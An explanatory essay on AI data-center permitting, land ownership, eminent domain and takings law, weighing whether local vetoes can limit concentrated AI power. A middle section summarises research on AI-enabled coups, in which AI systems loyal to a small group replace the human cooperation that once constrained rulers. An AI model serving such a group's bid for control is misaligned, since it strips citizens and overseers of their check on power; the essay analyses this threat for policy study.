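# Property rights, local approval and public consultation as checks on concentrated AI power

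## Why building AI infrastructure needs other people's permission

Large AI systems run in data centers, which companies cannot build without other people's permission. They need land, electricity and water that others control, and permits from two or three levels of government. In the United States, most of the people who can refuse are outside Washington: landowners, county boards, town councils, state agencies, utilities and judges. One argument in AI governance is that this scattered power to refuse protects against concentrated power, because companies have to bargain with anyone whose consent they need. Critics call this a *vetocracy*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's word for a system in which so many actors can block decisions that little gets done.

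Both camps are arguing about veto points, the steps at which a person or body can stop or delay a project by withholding consent, approval or a favourable ruling. A veto holder's leverage is whatever the builder will concede to get that consent. This leverage is limited because the builder can also wait, build elsewhere, or persuade a higher authority to override the refusal, and has no reason to concede more than it would lose by taking the best of these alternatives.

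### What an AI data center consumes

A data center contains rows of server racks, cooling that runs constantly, and batteries and generators in case the grid fails. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026), a policy brief for the Rockefeller Institute of Government, defines the largest class, "hyperscale", as sites with at least 5,000 servers and 100,000 square feet. A hyperscale site rated at 100 megawatts (MW) uses about as much electricity in a year as 81,000 American homes. The sites that matter for advanced AI are roughly that size or larger.

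Take the campus at Abilene, Texas, the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion building programme for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It has eight buildings on 1,100 acres, according to a fact sheet from Oracle (2025), the cloud company that owns the chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing through satellite images, permits and company filings, puts the computers' own power capacity at 824 MW and the capital cost at $31.2 billion. The last two buildings in that total, in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, rest on an estimate that they started up around the beginning of November 2026; Oracle had confirmed six by September. Cooling and electrical losses come on top, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projects about 1.2 gigawatts (GW) for the finished site. San Diego, for comparison, draws about 800 MW on average. (A data center's capacity is a maximum, and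 typical use runs at 60–80% of it.)

The Abilene campus is expected to use little water once it is running. Large data centers that cool by evaporation can use up to 5 million gallons a day, according to an estimate Scott reports. Abilene recirculates the same liquid in a closed loop, and Oracle expects each building to need about 12,625 gallons a year for upkeep. That is about 101,000 gallons a year for the whole campus, roughly what one American household uses. The figure is a company forecast, not a measurement, and it excludes the initial fill, which The Austin Chronicle's *Texas Is Still in Drought* reports as around a million gallons. At least six of the seven Stargate sites in the United States will use closed loops. Epoch AI explains the choice as a response to public concern about water. It expects closed loops to make the buildings more expensive but save the project time, so builders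 are already spending money to avoid objections.

### Training models and serving users

AI companies use these machines mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model by having thousands of chips process a huge body of data in sync, adjusting the model's internal numbers as they go. Inference is running a finished model to answer people's requests. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes the largest clusters.

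Training and inference load the grid differently. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, describe training as a steady industrial load that keeps chips at or near full power for several days to several months. Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3 models on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The load from inference rises and falls over the day and week with user demand, and the operator cannot delay requests without making users wait.

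That difference affects where a company can build. The literature surveyed in Ma's *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) puts power availability first in choosing any site, but fibre-optic links and nearness to internet exchanges matter nearly as much, especially for work where delay matters. A training run has no customer waiting on it, so a company has more freedom to put one far from any city. Meta is building Hyperion, its largest training cluster, on what WRKF's *Meta is investing $40B more to expand Richland Parish data center project* (2026) describes as former farmland in a sparsely populated part of Louisiana, with a campus that will eventually cover more than 3,200 acres. Meta plans 5 GW of computing capacity there, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects only about 1.6 GW at its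 2028 completion date, so the 5 GW figure is best read as an ambition.

In practice, few sites do only one job. Oracle says OpenAI both trains and runs its models on Oracle's cloud, whose flagship site is Abilene, and operators can split a site between many tasks and users. Across the whole company, OpenAI used about half of its 2025 computing for research and training and half for serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A town that wanted to turn away frontier training but keep ordinary cloud services would struggle to do so with the usual zoning rules. *Data Centers* (McElfish, 2024) lists typical topics of such rules, including building size, setbacks, water, generators, noise, lighting and fire safety, but not what the computers are used for.

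### One project, from land option to operation

Suppose a developer wants to build a 300 MW data center campus on farmland outside a mid-sized American town and has a cloud company ready to occupy it.

The developer starts with the farmer, usually by offering to pay for an option, which is the right to buy the land at a fixed price within a fixed time. An option lets the developer hold the site cheaply while seeking everyone else's agreement, without having to buy the land if somebody refuses. The farmer can turn the offer down for any reason or none.

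Next comes the local government, which Utah Legislature staff, in a 2026 guide to that state's approvals, call the primary entry point for development. Cities and counties have only the land-use powers that state law gives them, and McElfish sorts their review of data centers into three tracks:

- **By right.** The zoning code already lists data centers as a permitted use on that land. Staff check the plans against the code and approve them if they comply, with no vote.
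- **Special exception** (also "special use" or "conditional use" permit). The code allows the use only after a hearing and a decision on this particular project.
- **Rezoning.** The code does not allow the use, and the elected council must vote to change the map.

Building a data center on farmland would normally require rezoning. Large campuses typically need either rezoning or a special permit, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Data center development* (2026), but requirements vary widely with the local code. The National League of Cities (2025) gives two examples from Virginia. Fairfax County allows data centers by right in selected industrial and commercial zones, within limits on size and location, so staff can approve them without a public hearing. Harrisonburg ended by-right approval and now requires a special permit, which involves a public hearing, even in industrial zones.

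Local approval can also depend on utilities. One draft local law, *Data Center Zoning Ordinance*, would require applicants to submit written confirmation from the electricity provider and the water utility that each has enough capacity. Under such a rule, a utility without spare capacity could block a zoning application before any official votes on it.

A data center developer also needs permits from the state environmental agency. Backup generators require them under the Clean Air Act, and withdrawing water or discharging wastewater may require others. The agency can refuse a project that fails to meet legal standards, but it has no general authority to decide that the state has enough data centers.

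Electricity is usually the hardest thing to get. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (2026) notes that data centers have generally bought it from the local utility. State utility commissions regulate these companies and approve large new connections and the grid upgrades they require. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* points out that in some states this gives commissions a say over where data centers are built. The deals can be very large. Meta's agreement with the utility Entergy Louisiana for its Hyperion data center will fund seven new gas-fired plants and three grid batteries, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. A developer can partly avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site, as at least three of the Stargate sites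 will do with natural gas. But a gas plant needs its own air permit from an environmental agency, and perhaps a pipeline.

No single federal law governs where data centers go, and because each one has a compact footprint, state and local authorities typically decide where it is built (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A federal agency gets involved when the project uses federal land or money, which can trigger the National Environmental Policy Act (the law that requires agencies to study environmental effects before they decide), or when something such as a connecting pipeline needs federal approval.

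Opponents in some towns have sued, arguing that officials skipped a required step in granting permits, and lawyers writing on Mondaq advise developers to get confirmation that local approvals are "final and unappealable" before relying on them. Developers then need grading and building permits, which are routine by comparison. Permits can also carry monitoring, reporting and renewal duties that continue once the site is operating.

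Getting permission can take longer than building. Maryland Tech Council's *Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026) gives 12 to 24 months for rezoning, 12 to 18 for a preliminary plan and 6 to 9 for a site plan, which add up to between two and a half and just over four years if done one after another. That total is probably on the high side, because the steps may overlap and an industry group has an interest in showing how slow the process is. Still, Abilene's first building took about sixteen months from land clearing to operation.

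### Four strengths of veto point

The people the developer had to deal with do not all hold the same kind of power. It comes in roughly four strengths.

| Strength | Who holds it in the example | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right to refuse | The farmer; the council voting on rezoning | The developer can try other land or another county, and the state can narrow the council's powers |
| Right to impose conditions | The board granting a special permit; the environmental agency; the utility commission | Conditions need a basis in law and must leave the project worth building |
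| Right to be heard | Residents at hearings; people commenting on an environmental study | Officials may listen and then approve |
| Right to sue | Neighbours and others whom the approval harms | The claim must rest on a legal error, and officials can often correct the error and approve again |

A right to be heard, which lawyers and planners would call procedural consultation, places a legal duty on decision-makers to notify people, hear them or study the effects before deciding. It need not give anyone the power to refuse, and it can have very little effect on the decision. In spring 2026, the county commissioners of Box Elder, Utah, voted unanimously to advance a 40,000-acre data center project despite local protests, The Regulatory Review reports.

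A board can also approve a project with conditions, and most of the bargaining may happen over these, because they give the board something to trade. By-right approval removes that leverage, which is why the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group critical of the industry, objects to it in *Establish Conditional Use Permits*. The companion guide, *Establish Conditional Use Permitting for Data Centers*, adds that a local government can revoke a conditional permit if the operator later breaks the terms. On paper, that makes conditional permitting the only local power in the example that still applies after the builder has spent the money.

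Lawsuits check a project mostly by delaying it. To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy; state rules vary. Even a weak case can give plaintiffs leverage if the developer has billions of dollars tied up until it is resolved.

A stronger legal right doesn't always give its holder more leverage over a developer. The farmer's right to refuse is nearly absolute, but the developer can usually find another farm. The utility and its regulator have a more qualified power over something much scarcer, a large grid connection, so a developer will probably concede more to them. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group that works on data center land use, says local zoning is often communities' best chance, and sometimes their only one, of influencing a project. That looks right for ordinary residents,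 who elect the council and can attend its meetings in large numbers, but it doesn't follow that the council controls what the developer needs most.

### Who would be checked

The concern is AI power concentration, in which a small group gains control over others through its control of advanced AI. In the corporate form, the group runs a company and uses its lead in AI to dominate markets or escape control by regulators and voters. In the governmental form, officials use AI for surveillance, policing, administration or war, so that they depend less on the cooperation of citizens and their own staff. Veto points constrain companies more than governments. A county can refuse a company, but governments write the permitting rules, and the federal government has its own land. A July 2025 executive order, which Scott describes, opened federal land to data centers and promised faster federal permits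 for large AI projects.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data don't cover every chip. These companies are called hyperscalers because they run very large fleets of data centers, though some lists leave Oracle out. Chinese companies together held just over 5% of capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's 2026 directory of 99 AI data centers belong to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX), Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft.

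OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, make some of the best-known models, but cloud partners own virtually all the computing they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Much of the rest goes to uses such as advertising systems and ordinary cloud customers.

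The applicant at a zoning hearing may not be the company whose power is in question. Crusoe developed the Abilene campus, Oracle owns the chips in it, and OpenAI uses them. At other Stargate sites, the developers are firms such as Vantage and STACK, which few residents will have heard of. The conditions a local board writes into a permit bind the permit holder, which may be neither the owner of the computers nor the company that decides what they run.

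## The argument that local vetoes can check concentrated AI power

A town council that turns down a data center gains no say over the AI that would have run there. The case for thinking that its refusal still protects people rests on a wider theory about why the powerful accept limits. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Anyone seeking power over a society has needed many people to cooperate, as soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, and those people could refuse.
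2. Advanced AI could do much of their work, so a small group might stop needing them.
3. Elections, courts and other formal checks developed at human speed, and may not keep up with a group that commands a vast AI workforce.
4. AI still needs data centers, and building them takes land, electricity, water and permission that other people control.
5. Those people can refuse, or ask for something in return for agreeing.
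6. What they block or obtain limits the power a small group can gain through AI.
7. So a government that removes their ability to refuse, in order to build faster, also weakens a protection against AI power concentration.

Researchers who study AI-enabled coups have argued for the claims about cooperation and speed, and commentators on the data center fights have argued that construction gives citizens leverage. The conclusion that this leverage limits anyone's power over AI, and that removing it would be dangerous, is mostly an inference from combining the two and is the part of the argument most open to doubt.

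### Why power has needed cooperation

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators need military personnel, civil servants and workers. Each of these groups can stop cooperating, so power is spread out even in a dictatorship. AI systems loyal to one leader could replace them all, and a general strike would then achieve little because the AI workers would carry on.

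The three researchers say this would require AI to be far more capable than it was when they wrote, and institutions such as the army to deploy it. They also expect pressure to make such systems obey the law over any leader, but doubt it would always succeed.

The legal scholar Stephen Holmes (2026) argues in *The AI curse* that AI only has to make elites less dependent on ordinary people, not make ordinary people useless. He cites states that needed mass armies and so had to win some consent from the men they recruited, and rich city-dwellers who paid for sewers because disease spread from poor districts to their own. He compares an automated economy to an oil state, whose rulers have less reason to bargain with the public because their wealth comes from elsewhere. Davidson similarly told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast on AI risk, that industrialisation helped democracy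 emerge because countries gained from having a free and educated population, and that AI may remove that gain.

These histories are simplified. A ruler's need for people's cooperation gives them something to bargain with, but it doesn't reliably get them a vote. Tsarist Russia conscripted millions of men before it had an elected parliament.

In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar also said that existing checks and balances evolved "to work at human speeds and human capability levels", and she thinks it is unclear whether they will carry over. Running Amazon or invading a country takes thousands of willing people, which limits how extreme a project can get. A small group with millions of AI workers might not face that limit, and might act before a court or legislature could respond. Hadshar added that she would not be very worried about extreme concentration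 of power if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time.

### Why construction might be an exception

Construction will probably stay slow for longer than research. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note on how fast AI could expand physical industry, gives two reasons. Robots have much less data to learn from than chatbots, and building a complex factory takes longer than training an AI system. If that holds, an AI company could speed up its research enormously and still have to wait for buildings. A county hearing that takes months might then be one of the few processes that outsiders have time to influence, although this last point is an inference.

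Holmes argues that citizens can withhold consent because the industry cannot manufacture land, water, electricity or local permission. He calls local permission one of the last forms of leverage they have. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang reaches the same view in *Democracy vs. data centers*, noting that Americans have had little influence over how companies train AI, which products they release and which jobs they automate. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) goes furthest, calling a moratorium (a temporary halt to permits or construction) the only leverage available for winning democratic control of AI.

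Permission to build is a weaker check than the cooperation it would replace, because a soldier or civil servant can stop cooperating at any time, while a council usually decides only once. After the data center opens, its operator can largely ignore the council unless the permit carries conditions. The council regains leverage only when the company wants to build again.

Companies do currently want to build on an enormous scale. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders put American companies' spending on data centers this year at about $750 billion. Even so, in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), they doubt that opposing construction does much to check the companies' power. They argue that companies can win the fights that matter to them and tolerate losing a good share of the others, while the companies' larger aims of capturing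 the value of whole industries and influencing elections get less attention.

Schneier and Sanders also think demand for large data centers may fall as smaller models run on phones and laptops, and local leverage would fall with it. This drop in demand seems more likely for everyday AI use than for training frontier models.

### Countries that build without asking

Dispersing power inside a democracy could reduce its power abroad. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers a future in which AI and robots replace human labour in factories, and industrial output doubles every few years or even every few months. Authoritarian countries might then grow faster, because they can save and reinvest more of what they produce, or because they are more willing to ignore environmental rules. Power would shift away from democracies, perhaps decisively.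 Davidson and MacAskill discuss the same possibility in Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, including whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to human-level AI and still win the industrial one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are writing about environmental rules in general. Extending their point to zoning votes is a further inference, though a reasonable one.

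The idea has some historical support. *Regimes and industrialization* tests it on 200 years of data from most of the world's countries and concludes that industrialisation is one of the few areas where autocracies may have a significant advantage. However, the paper's explanation concerns heavy industry and rests partly on autocratic leaders' particular security worries. China's record with data centers is less impressive. Zhang reports that developers there face little institutional resistance, but that generous local subsidies have left many facilities running well below capacity.

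In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative, Davidson suggests that one bloc would most likely outgrow the rest if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips. If so, access to chips would probably matter more to the outcome than how quickly a county approves a building. He names a coup inside the United States as another route, because a small group in full control could block the trade that lets other countries catch up. A country that gave up its internal checks to stay ahead might make that kind of coup easier.

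### Property as dispersed power

The idea that private ownership restrains the powerful is much older than AI. In his 1792 essay "Property", James Madison counted a person's opinions, religious beliefs and safety as property along with land and goods, and argued that a just government protects all of them. Where power is excessive, he wrote, no one's possessions or opinions are safe. But he was describing what governments owe to owners and did not argue that owners check one another. He treated monopolies as something governments impose.

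In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman argued that private ownership separates economic power from political power, so that each can offset the other. One of his examples is political dissent. In a capitalist country wealth has many owners, so someone who wants to campaign against capitalism needs to persuade only a few rich people to pay for it, as Friedrich Engels paid for Karl Marx. Under socialism the state controls the jobs and the money, so a dissenter has no other source of support.

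Friedman's dissenter is safe because one willing owner is enough. That is close to the reverse of what the argument about data centers requires, because a developer also needs only one willing owner and can buy from another farmer if the first refuses. Dispersed ownership protects people against a single authority that could refuse them everything, but it does much less to stop a rich buyer who can go to other sellers.

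Charles Reich's article "The New Property" (1964) concerns people who depend on things the government can take away, such as licences, contracts, jobs and welfare payments. Reich argued that property draws a circle around its owner, inside which the state must justify any interference. A benefit that officials can cancel gives no such protection, so he wanted the law to treat more of these benefits as rights. Holmes raises the same problem on a larger scale when he imagines a society living on stipends from automated wealth that most people neither own nor govern. A farmer who can refuse to sell has the kind of independence Reich valued, while a neighbour who rents can only take part in the hearing.

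Owning land also doesn't guarantee a share of new wealth. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but still mostly missed out on the wealth it created. Property rights also protect AI companies that buy land. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries or companies with an early lead could lock it in by buying land or exclusive rights to the best sites for generating power before anyone else sees their value.

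### What extra vetoes do

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Each veto player accepts only changes it prefers to the status quo, so a change can pass only if all of them prefer it. Adding a veto player can narrow the range of changes that can pass or leave it the same, but cannot widen it.

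A county with no data centers might have to decide how many megawatts to allow. Suppose its council would ideally like 200 MW and judges proposals by how far they are from that figure. It would accept anything up to 400 MW, since any such amount is at least as close to 200 as zero is. A utility whose ideal is 100 MW would accept anything up to 200 MW, so if both have to agree, the limit is 200 MW. Adding a water board whose ideal is 50 MW lowers the limit to 100 MW. Adding a development agency whose ideal is 300 MW changes nothing, because it would accept everything the others accept. If approval is also required from a body that wants no data centers, none can be approved.

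Adding vetoes makes change harder, or at least no easier, whether the change is good or bad. An approval requirement that stops a campus built for mass surveillance could also stop one built for medical research. Tsebelis called the result policy stability, and its value depends on how good the status quo is.

In a land-use fight, a veto preserves the current use of the land. The distribution of power over AI can still change, because companies keep improving models in the data centers they already have, which critics say is one way vetoes favour incumbents. Tsebelis's result would apply directly to AI power only if companies needed someone's agreement to gain more of it. A veto over one building doesn't create that requirement if companies can use another building instead.

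### What one refusal is worth

A developer needs every approval the law requires at the site where it builds, but it needs only one site where it can get them all. A town may therefore have little leverage even if its veto is legally solid.

A company wants to build in a town that is refusing. If it waits a year for the town to change its mind, it loses $3.65 billion, at $10 million a day. (That is the right order of magnitude for a very large project: a 10% annual return on the $31.2 billion estimated cost of Abilene would come to about $8.5 million a day.) Moving to another site would cost $400 million. Overriding the refusal with a lawsuit would cost $50 million. The company's cheapest alternative sets the ceiling:

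leverage = the smallest of $3.65 billion (delay), $400 million (relocation) and $50 million (override) = $50 million

The town can extract at most $50 million, because the company will sue if it asks for more. The cost of delay doesn't raise that limit as long as the company can sue, even though it makes the town look powerful.

The town can ask for more when the company loses its cheapest alternative. If the courts made it clear that the refusal was lawful and no suit could succeed, the company's best alternative would be to move, and the town could ask for up to $400 million. If every other site also refused, the company could only wait, and the town could ask for billions.

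The $50 million figure applies only if the lawsuit doesn't delay the opening, for example because the company is waiting for its grid connection anyway. If each day in court delayed the opening by a day, the lawsuit would cost $50 million plus $10 million a day, and after 35 days it would cost more than moving.

Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, which has about 3,000 residents, voted to reject a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle. According to Schneier and Sanders, the developers sued and forced a settlement that let the project go ahead.

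The $50 million ceiling applies to the cost of any concession to the company. New water pipes might cost less than that. The company would promise not to sell a model to police forces only if it expected to lose less than $50 million as a result.

### Why it matters whether towns refuse together

The cost of relocating depends on what other towns do. Suppose the company has candidate sites in five towns and is stuck only if all five refuse. If each town has a 50% chance of refusing and decides independently, the chance that all five refuse is about 3%. If each has a 90% chance of refusing, it is 59%, so the company still finds a site about four times in ten. With 20 towns at the same 90%, the chance that all of them refuse falls to 12%.

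But towns probably don't decide independently, because residents read the same news and campaigners share tactics. In a Gallup survey that Holmes cites, 71% of Americans opposed a data center in their own area, though that doesn't mean 71% of councils would vote no. Suppose the national mood is hostile half the time, when each town has a 90% chance of refusing, and friendly the other half, when each has a 10% chance. The average town still refuses half the time, but the chance that all five refuse is about 30%, compared with about 3% if they decided separately.

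| How the five towns decide | Chance that a given town refuses | Chance that all five refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 50% | 3% |
| Independently | 90% | 59% |
| Following a shared national mood | 50% on average | 30% |

Organisers can raise the last figure by getting towns to act together. A statewide moratorium makes moving hardest because it closes every site in the state at once, and Zhang counts at least 11 states where lawmakers have proposed one. But a moratorium can also make the refusal easier to override, because the company then has to win over one legislature instead of dozens of councils.

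### What the argument needs

Local vetoes can check AI power only if three factual conditions hold, and whether they hold can vary from place to place.

- **Builders cannot easily move.** The training of frontier models, which matters most to the argument, is also the easiest work to move. In the long run the options may widen a great deal: MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine solar farms on the high seas or in space, where there are no councils to ask.
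- **Nobody can cheaply override a refusal.** Holmes himself lists the tools a determined government could use: eminent domain (taking private land for public use on payment of compensation), federal preemption of local siting rules, and emergency powers over the grid. Local vetoes are therefore weakest when the group gaining power is the government that holds those tools.
- **The people with the veto care about AI power.** Otherwise they will spend their leverage on quieter fans and lower bills. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes the land-use fights as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI's effect on jobs and daily life, which is related to a concern about who controls AI but isn't the same thing.

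A council's motives matter much more when it bargains than when it refuses. A council that rejects a data center campus because of the noise denies the company that site just as effectively as one that fears concentrated power, and if enough councils do the same, the company may end up with less computing capacity than it wanted. But a council that approves the campus in exchange for a sound wall and a new fire station has used up its leverage on that site without reducing the company's power over AI.

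## Land ownership and compensation claims

A landowner's right to refuse to sell gives her little leverage when the developer can buy other suitable land. She has far more if the developer needs her particular land, unless the law lets the developer take it and pay compensation.

### The right to refuse and the right to be paid

Lawyers usually describe how the law protects ownership in terms taken from "Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability", a 1972 article by Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed. Under a property rule, nobody can take what you own unless you agree to sell, so you set the price. Under a liability rule, somebody can take it without your agreement if they pay a price set by a court or another outsider.

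Calabresi and Melamed give the example of a tract of land that has a thousand owners and that a nearby town wants for a park. If every owner may refuse to sell, a few may hold out for a share of the town's gain, and the town may never get its park even though it would pay more than the land is worth to its owners. Forcing a sale at a set price solves that problem, but an owner who really values her land above that price loses it anyway.

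Ida Huddleston, who is 82, and her daughter Delsia Bare own farmland outside Maysville, Kentucky, that an unnamed AI company wanted for a data center campus. According to Gioino (2026), in *Meet the 82-year-old Kentucky grandma who turned down $26 million*, the company offered about $60,000 an acre for Huddleston's 71 acres and $48,000 an acre for Bare's 463. Farmland in the county sells for roughly $6,000 an acre, so at the ordinary price the 534 acres would bring about $3.2 million. Under a liability rule at that price, the company could have had the farm for $3.2 million whatever the family wanted. Under a property rule, the family could turn down more than $26 million, and did. (A court might award more than the farmland price if other developers were bidding nearby, which would narrow the gap.)

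Bare had signed a contract to sell, partly because she feared that the company would use eminent domain, but she and her mother soon pulled out. The company bought land from their neighbours instead. It assembled more than 2,000 acres, and the local planning commission has approved the rezoning. If the company builds, the data center will stand next to the Huddleston farm. The family kept its land, but its refusal did not stop the company from pursuing the project.

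### Eminent domain after Kelo

Eminent domain replaces a landowner's right to refuse a sale (a property rule) with a right to compensation (a liability rule). The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows governments to take private property only for "public use" and with "just compensation", which courts normally measure by market price. States can also give the power of eminent domain to private companies such as railways, pipeline operators and electric utilities.

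In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that economic development counted as a "public use" of land, even though private developers would end up with it. The Connecticut city wanted to clear a neighbourhood for offices, a hotel and new homes beside a Pfizer research centre, and Susette Kelo and several other owners refused to sell. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting, warned that the beneficiaries of such takings would be people with unusual political influence, including large corporations and developers. The land was still empty when Pfizer announced in 2009 that it was leaving New London.

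The majority left states free to set tighter limits, and more than 40 of them did. Some barred takings for private economic development outright, while others kept wide exceptions for "blighted" areas, a term officials can interpret broadly. Kentucky's 2006 law, one of the stricter ones, bars officials from condemning land and passing it to a private owner if the public would benefit only indirectly, through jobs or taxes. The company that wanted the Huddlestons' farm therefore probably could not have had it condemned for a campus, although fear of condemnation helped persuade Bare to sign.

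Legislatures generally let utilities keep the power to condemn land for transmission lines, on the ground that the lines serve everybody connected to the grid. A data center company that cannot force a farmer to sell can still receive electricity through lines that a utility builds across the land of farmers who object.

### The Piedmont line in Maryland

The Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project is a planned 500,000-volt power line that would run about 67 miles across three counties. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in Maryland and a dozen other states, chose the New Jersey company PSEG to build it. The Daily Record (2026) reports that PSEG told Maryland regulators the grid would be dangerously overloaded without more transmission, especially as companies build more data centers in Northern Virginia. The route is 150 feet wide and crosses more than 400 properties, according to Baltimore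 Fishbowl's *Court upholds eminent domain for MPRP in Maryland*.

For a while the owners seemed to have found a complete veto. The court opinion in FindLaw's *PSEG Renewable Transmission LLC v. Arentz Family, LP* lays out how it worked:

1. PSEG cannot condemn land until Maryland's Public Service Commission grants it a certificate.
2. The commission's reviewers would not treat the application as complete without field studies.
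3. PSEG could not do the field studies without entering the land.
4. The owners would not let it in.

PSEG sued, relying on a Maryland law that lets a body "having the power of eminent domain" enter private land to make surveys. The parties disputed whether PSEG had that power before it had the certificate. In June 2025 a federal judge decided that it probably did, for surveys only. Otherwise, he reasoned, no applicant could finish an application. His injunction let surveyors enter on 24 hours' notice. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld it on August 6, 2026.

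Part of the judge's reasoning could weaken landowners' bargaining power. To get the injunction, PSEG had to show that it would otherwise suffer harm that money could not later repair. The judge accepted revenue lost to delay as such harm, since PSEG could not recover it afterwards, and weighed it against what he considered brief and limited visits to the owners' land. But an owner who refuses access has little to bargain with besides delay. If a court treats the cost of delay as a reason to override a refusal, then the more the refusal costs the builder, the easier it is to override.

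Inversecondemnation's *CA4 puts the cart before the horse* (2026) calls the result "pre-eminent domain" and argues that PSEG should have pressed Maryland to fix its statute or its procedures. Sixty landowners have asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. They argue that an injunction should protect rights that already exist, and that the lower courts only predicted that PSEG had such a right, according to Condon's *Landowners petition U.S. Supreme Court in Piedmont power line case*. The justices should announce early in 2027 whether they will hear the case, according to WMAR's *Maryland landowners want Supreme Court to weigh in on eminent domain*.

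The ruling allows only surveys, and the commission can still reject the line. The state's review may well delay PSEG longer than the owners did. Reviewers estimate that an application like this one takes about thirty months. PSEG filed in December 2024, so the review would end around June 2027, when PSEG had agreed to have the line working.

### Minnesota in the 1970s

Farmers in Minnesota fought a similar line in the 1970s, when two electricity cooperatives wanted to carry power across their land from a coal plant in North Dakota. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* retells the story from Barry Casper and Paul Wellstone's book *Powerline*. The farmers began with town meetings and legal complaints, but gave up on these after concluding that special interests had captured the county and utility commissions. They blocked crews with farm machinery and piles of manure. Some, calling themselves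 "bolt weevils", shot out thousands of glass insulators and toppled towers, and the state sent troopers.

According to Zweifel-Keegan, the resistance delayed construction for years, but the cooperatives finished the line, and it has carried power since 1979. In 1977 the farmers did win a law that lets a farmer whose land such a line crosses require the utility to buy the whole property instead of just a strip. This is still a liability rule, since the farmer cannot keep the line out, but it makes crossing an objecting owner's farm more expensive, which gives the utility some reason to route around it.

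Zweifel-Keegan sees no sign so far that opponents of data centers are turning to sabotage.

### When the developer is the owner

Once a developer has bought land or obtained permits, it has property rights too, and the law may protect it, mainly through two doctrines, against a town that wants to stop its project.

A vested right lets an owner finish a project under the old rules once the owner has obtained valid permits and spent substantial money relying on them. It works like a property rule in the owner's favour, because the town cannot apply the new rules to that project at all. States disagree about when rights vest. Data center developers spend heavily on land, engineering and utility agreements before they break ground, so the exact date can decide a case, as Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) points out.

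A regulatory taking is a rule that limits the use of property so severely that the government must compensate the owner. This is a liability rule: the town may stop the project if it pays. The usual test comes from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the Supreme Court let the city block an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. Courts weigh three things:

- how much the rule costs the owner;
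- how far it upsets expectations on which the owner had reasonably invested;
- what kind of government action it is, for instance a physical intrusion or a general programme that adjusts burdens across many owners.

Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), an owner who loses all economically valuable use of the land normally wins without the court weighing other factors. In 2002 the Court held that a temporary halt, in that case a 32-month moratorium around Lake Tahoe, isn't automatically a taking, and that courts should assess such claims using the *Penn Central* factors.

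Suppose a developer owns 800 acres worth $4.8 million as farmland and $48 million as a data center site, based on Kentucky prices of $6,000 and $60,000 an acre. A permanent ban on data centers would eliminate 90% of the land's value. The developer would have a serious claim under the first factor, but could not claim a total loss because the land could still be farmed. A one-year moratorium would only delay the $48 million sale. At a 10% annual return, the delay would cost about $4.4 million, or 9% of the value, and courts rarely find a taking when the owner has lost less than half.

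A developer that holds only an option to buy is in a different position, because its option may expire while the moratorium lasts.

### Hill County, Texas

In May 2026 the commissioners of Hill County, a rural county in North Texas, voted 3–2 for a one-year moratorium on new data centers outside its towns. The developer RCM Hill sued in federal court on May 27 for $100 million, saying the moratorium had made its rights to buy 800 acres worthless. KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026) reports that the company said it had spent nearly $1 million on the project over more than 16 months. On June 4 the commissioners repealed the moratorium unanimously, saying they wanted to protect taxpayers.

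No court considered the takings claim. A one-year pause looks like a weak case under *Penn Central*, even allowing for the option. RCM Hill's better argument was that Texas counties have only the powers the state gives them, and the state never gave them the power to impose a moratorium. *Machines Fight Back* (National Law Review, 2026) describes this as perhaps the strongest line of attack. The county's attorney had questioned the moratorium's legality in May, according to FOX 4's *Texas county lifts data center moratorium amid pressure from developer lawsuit*.

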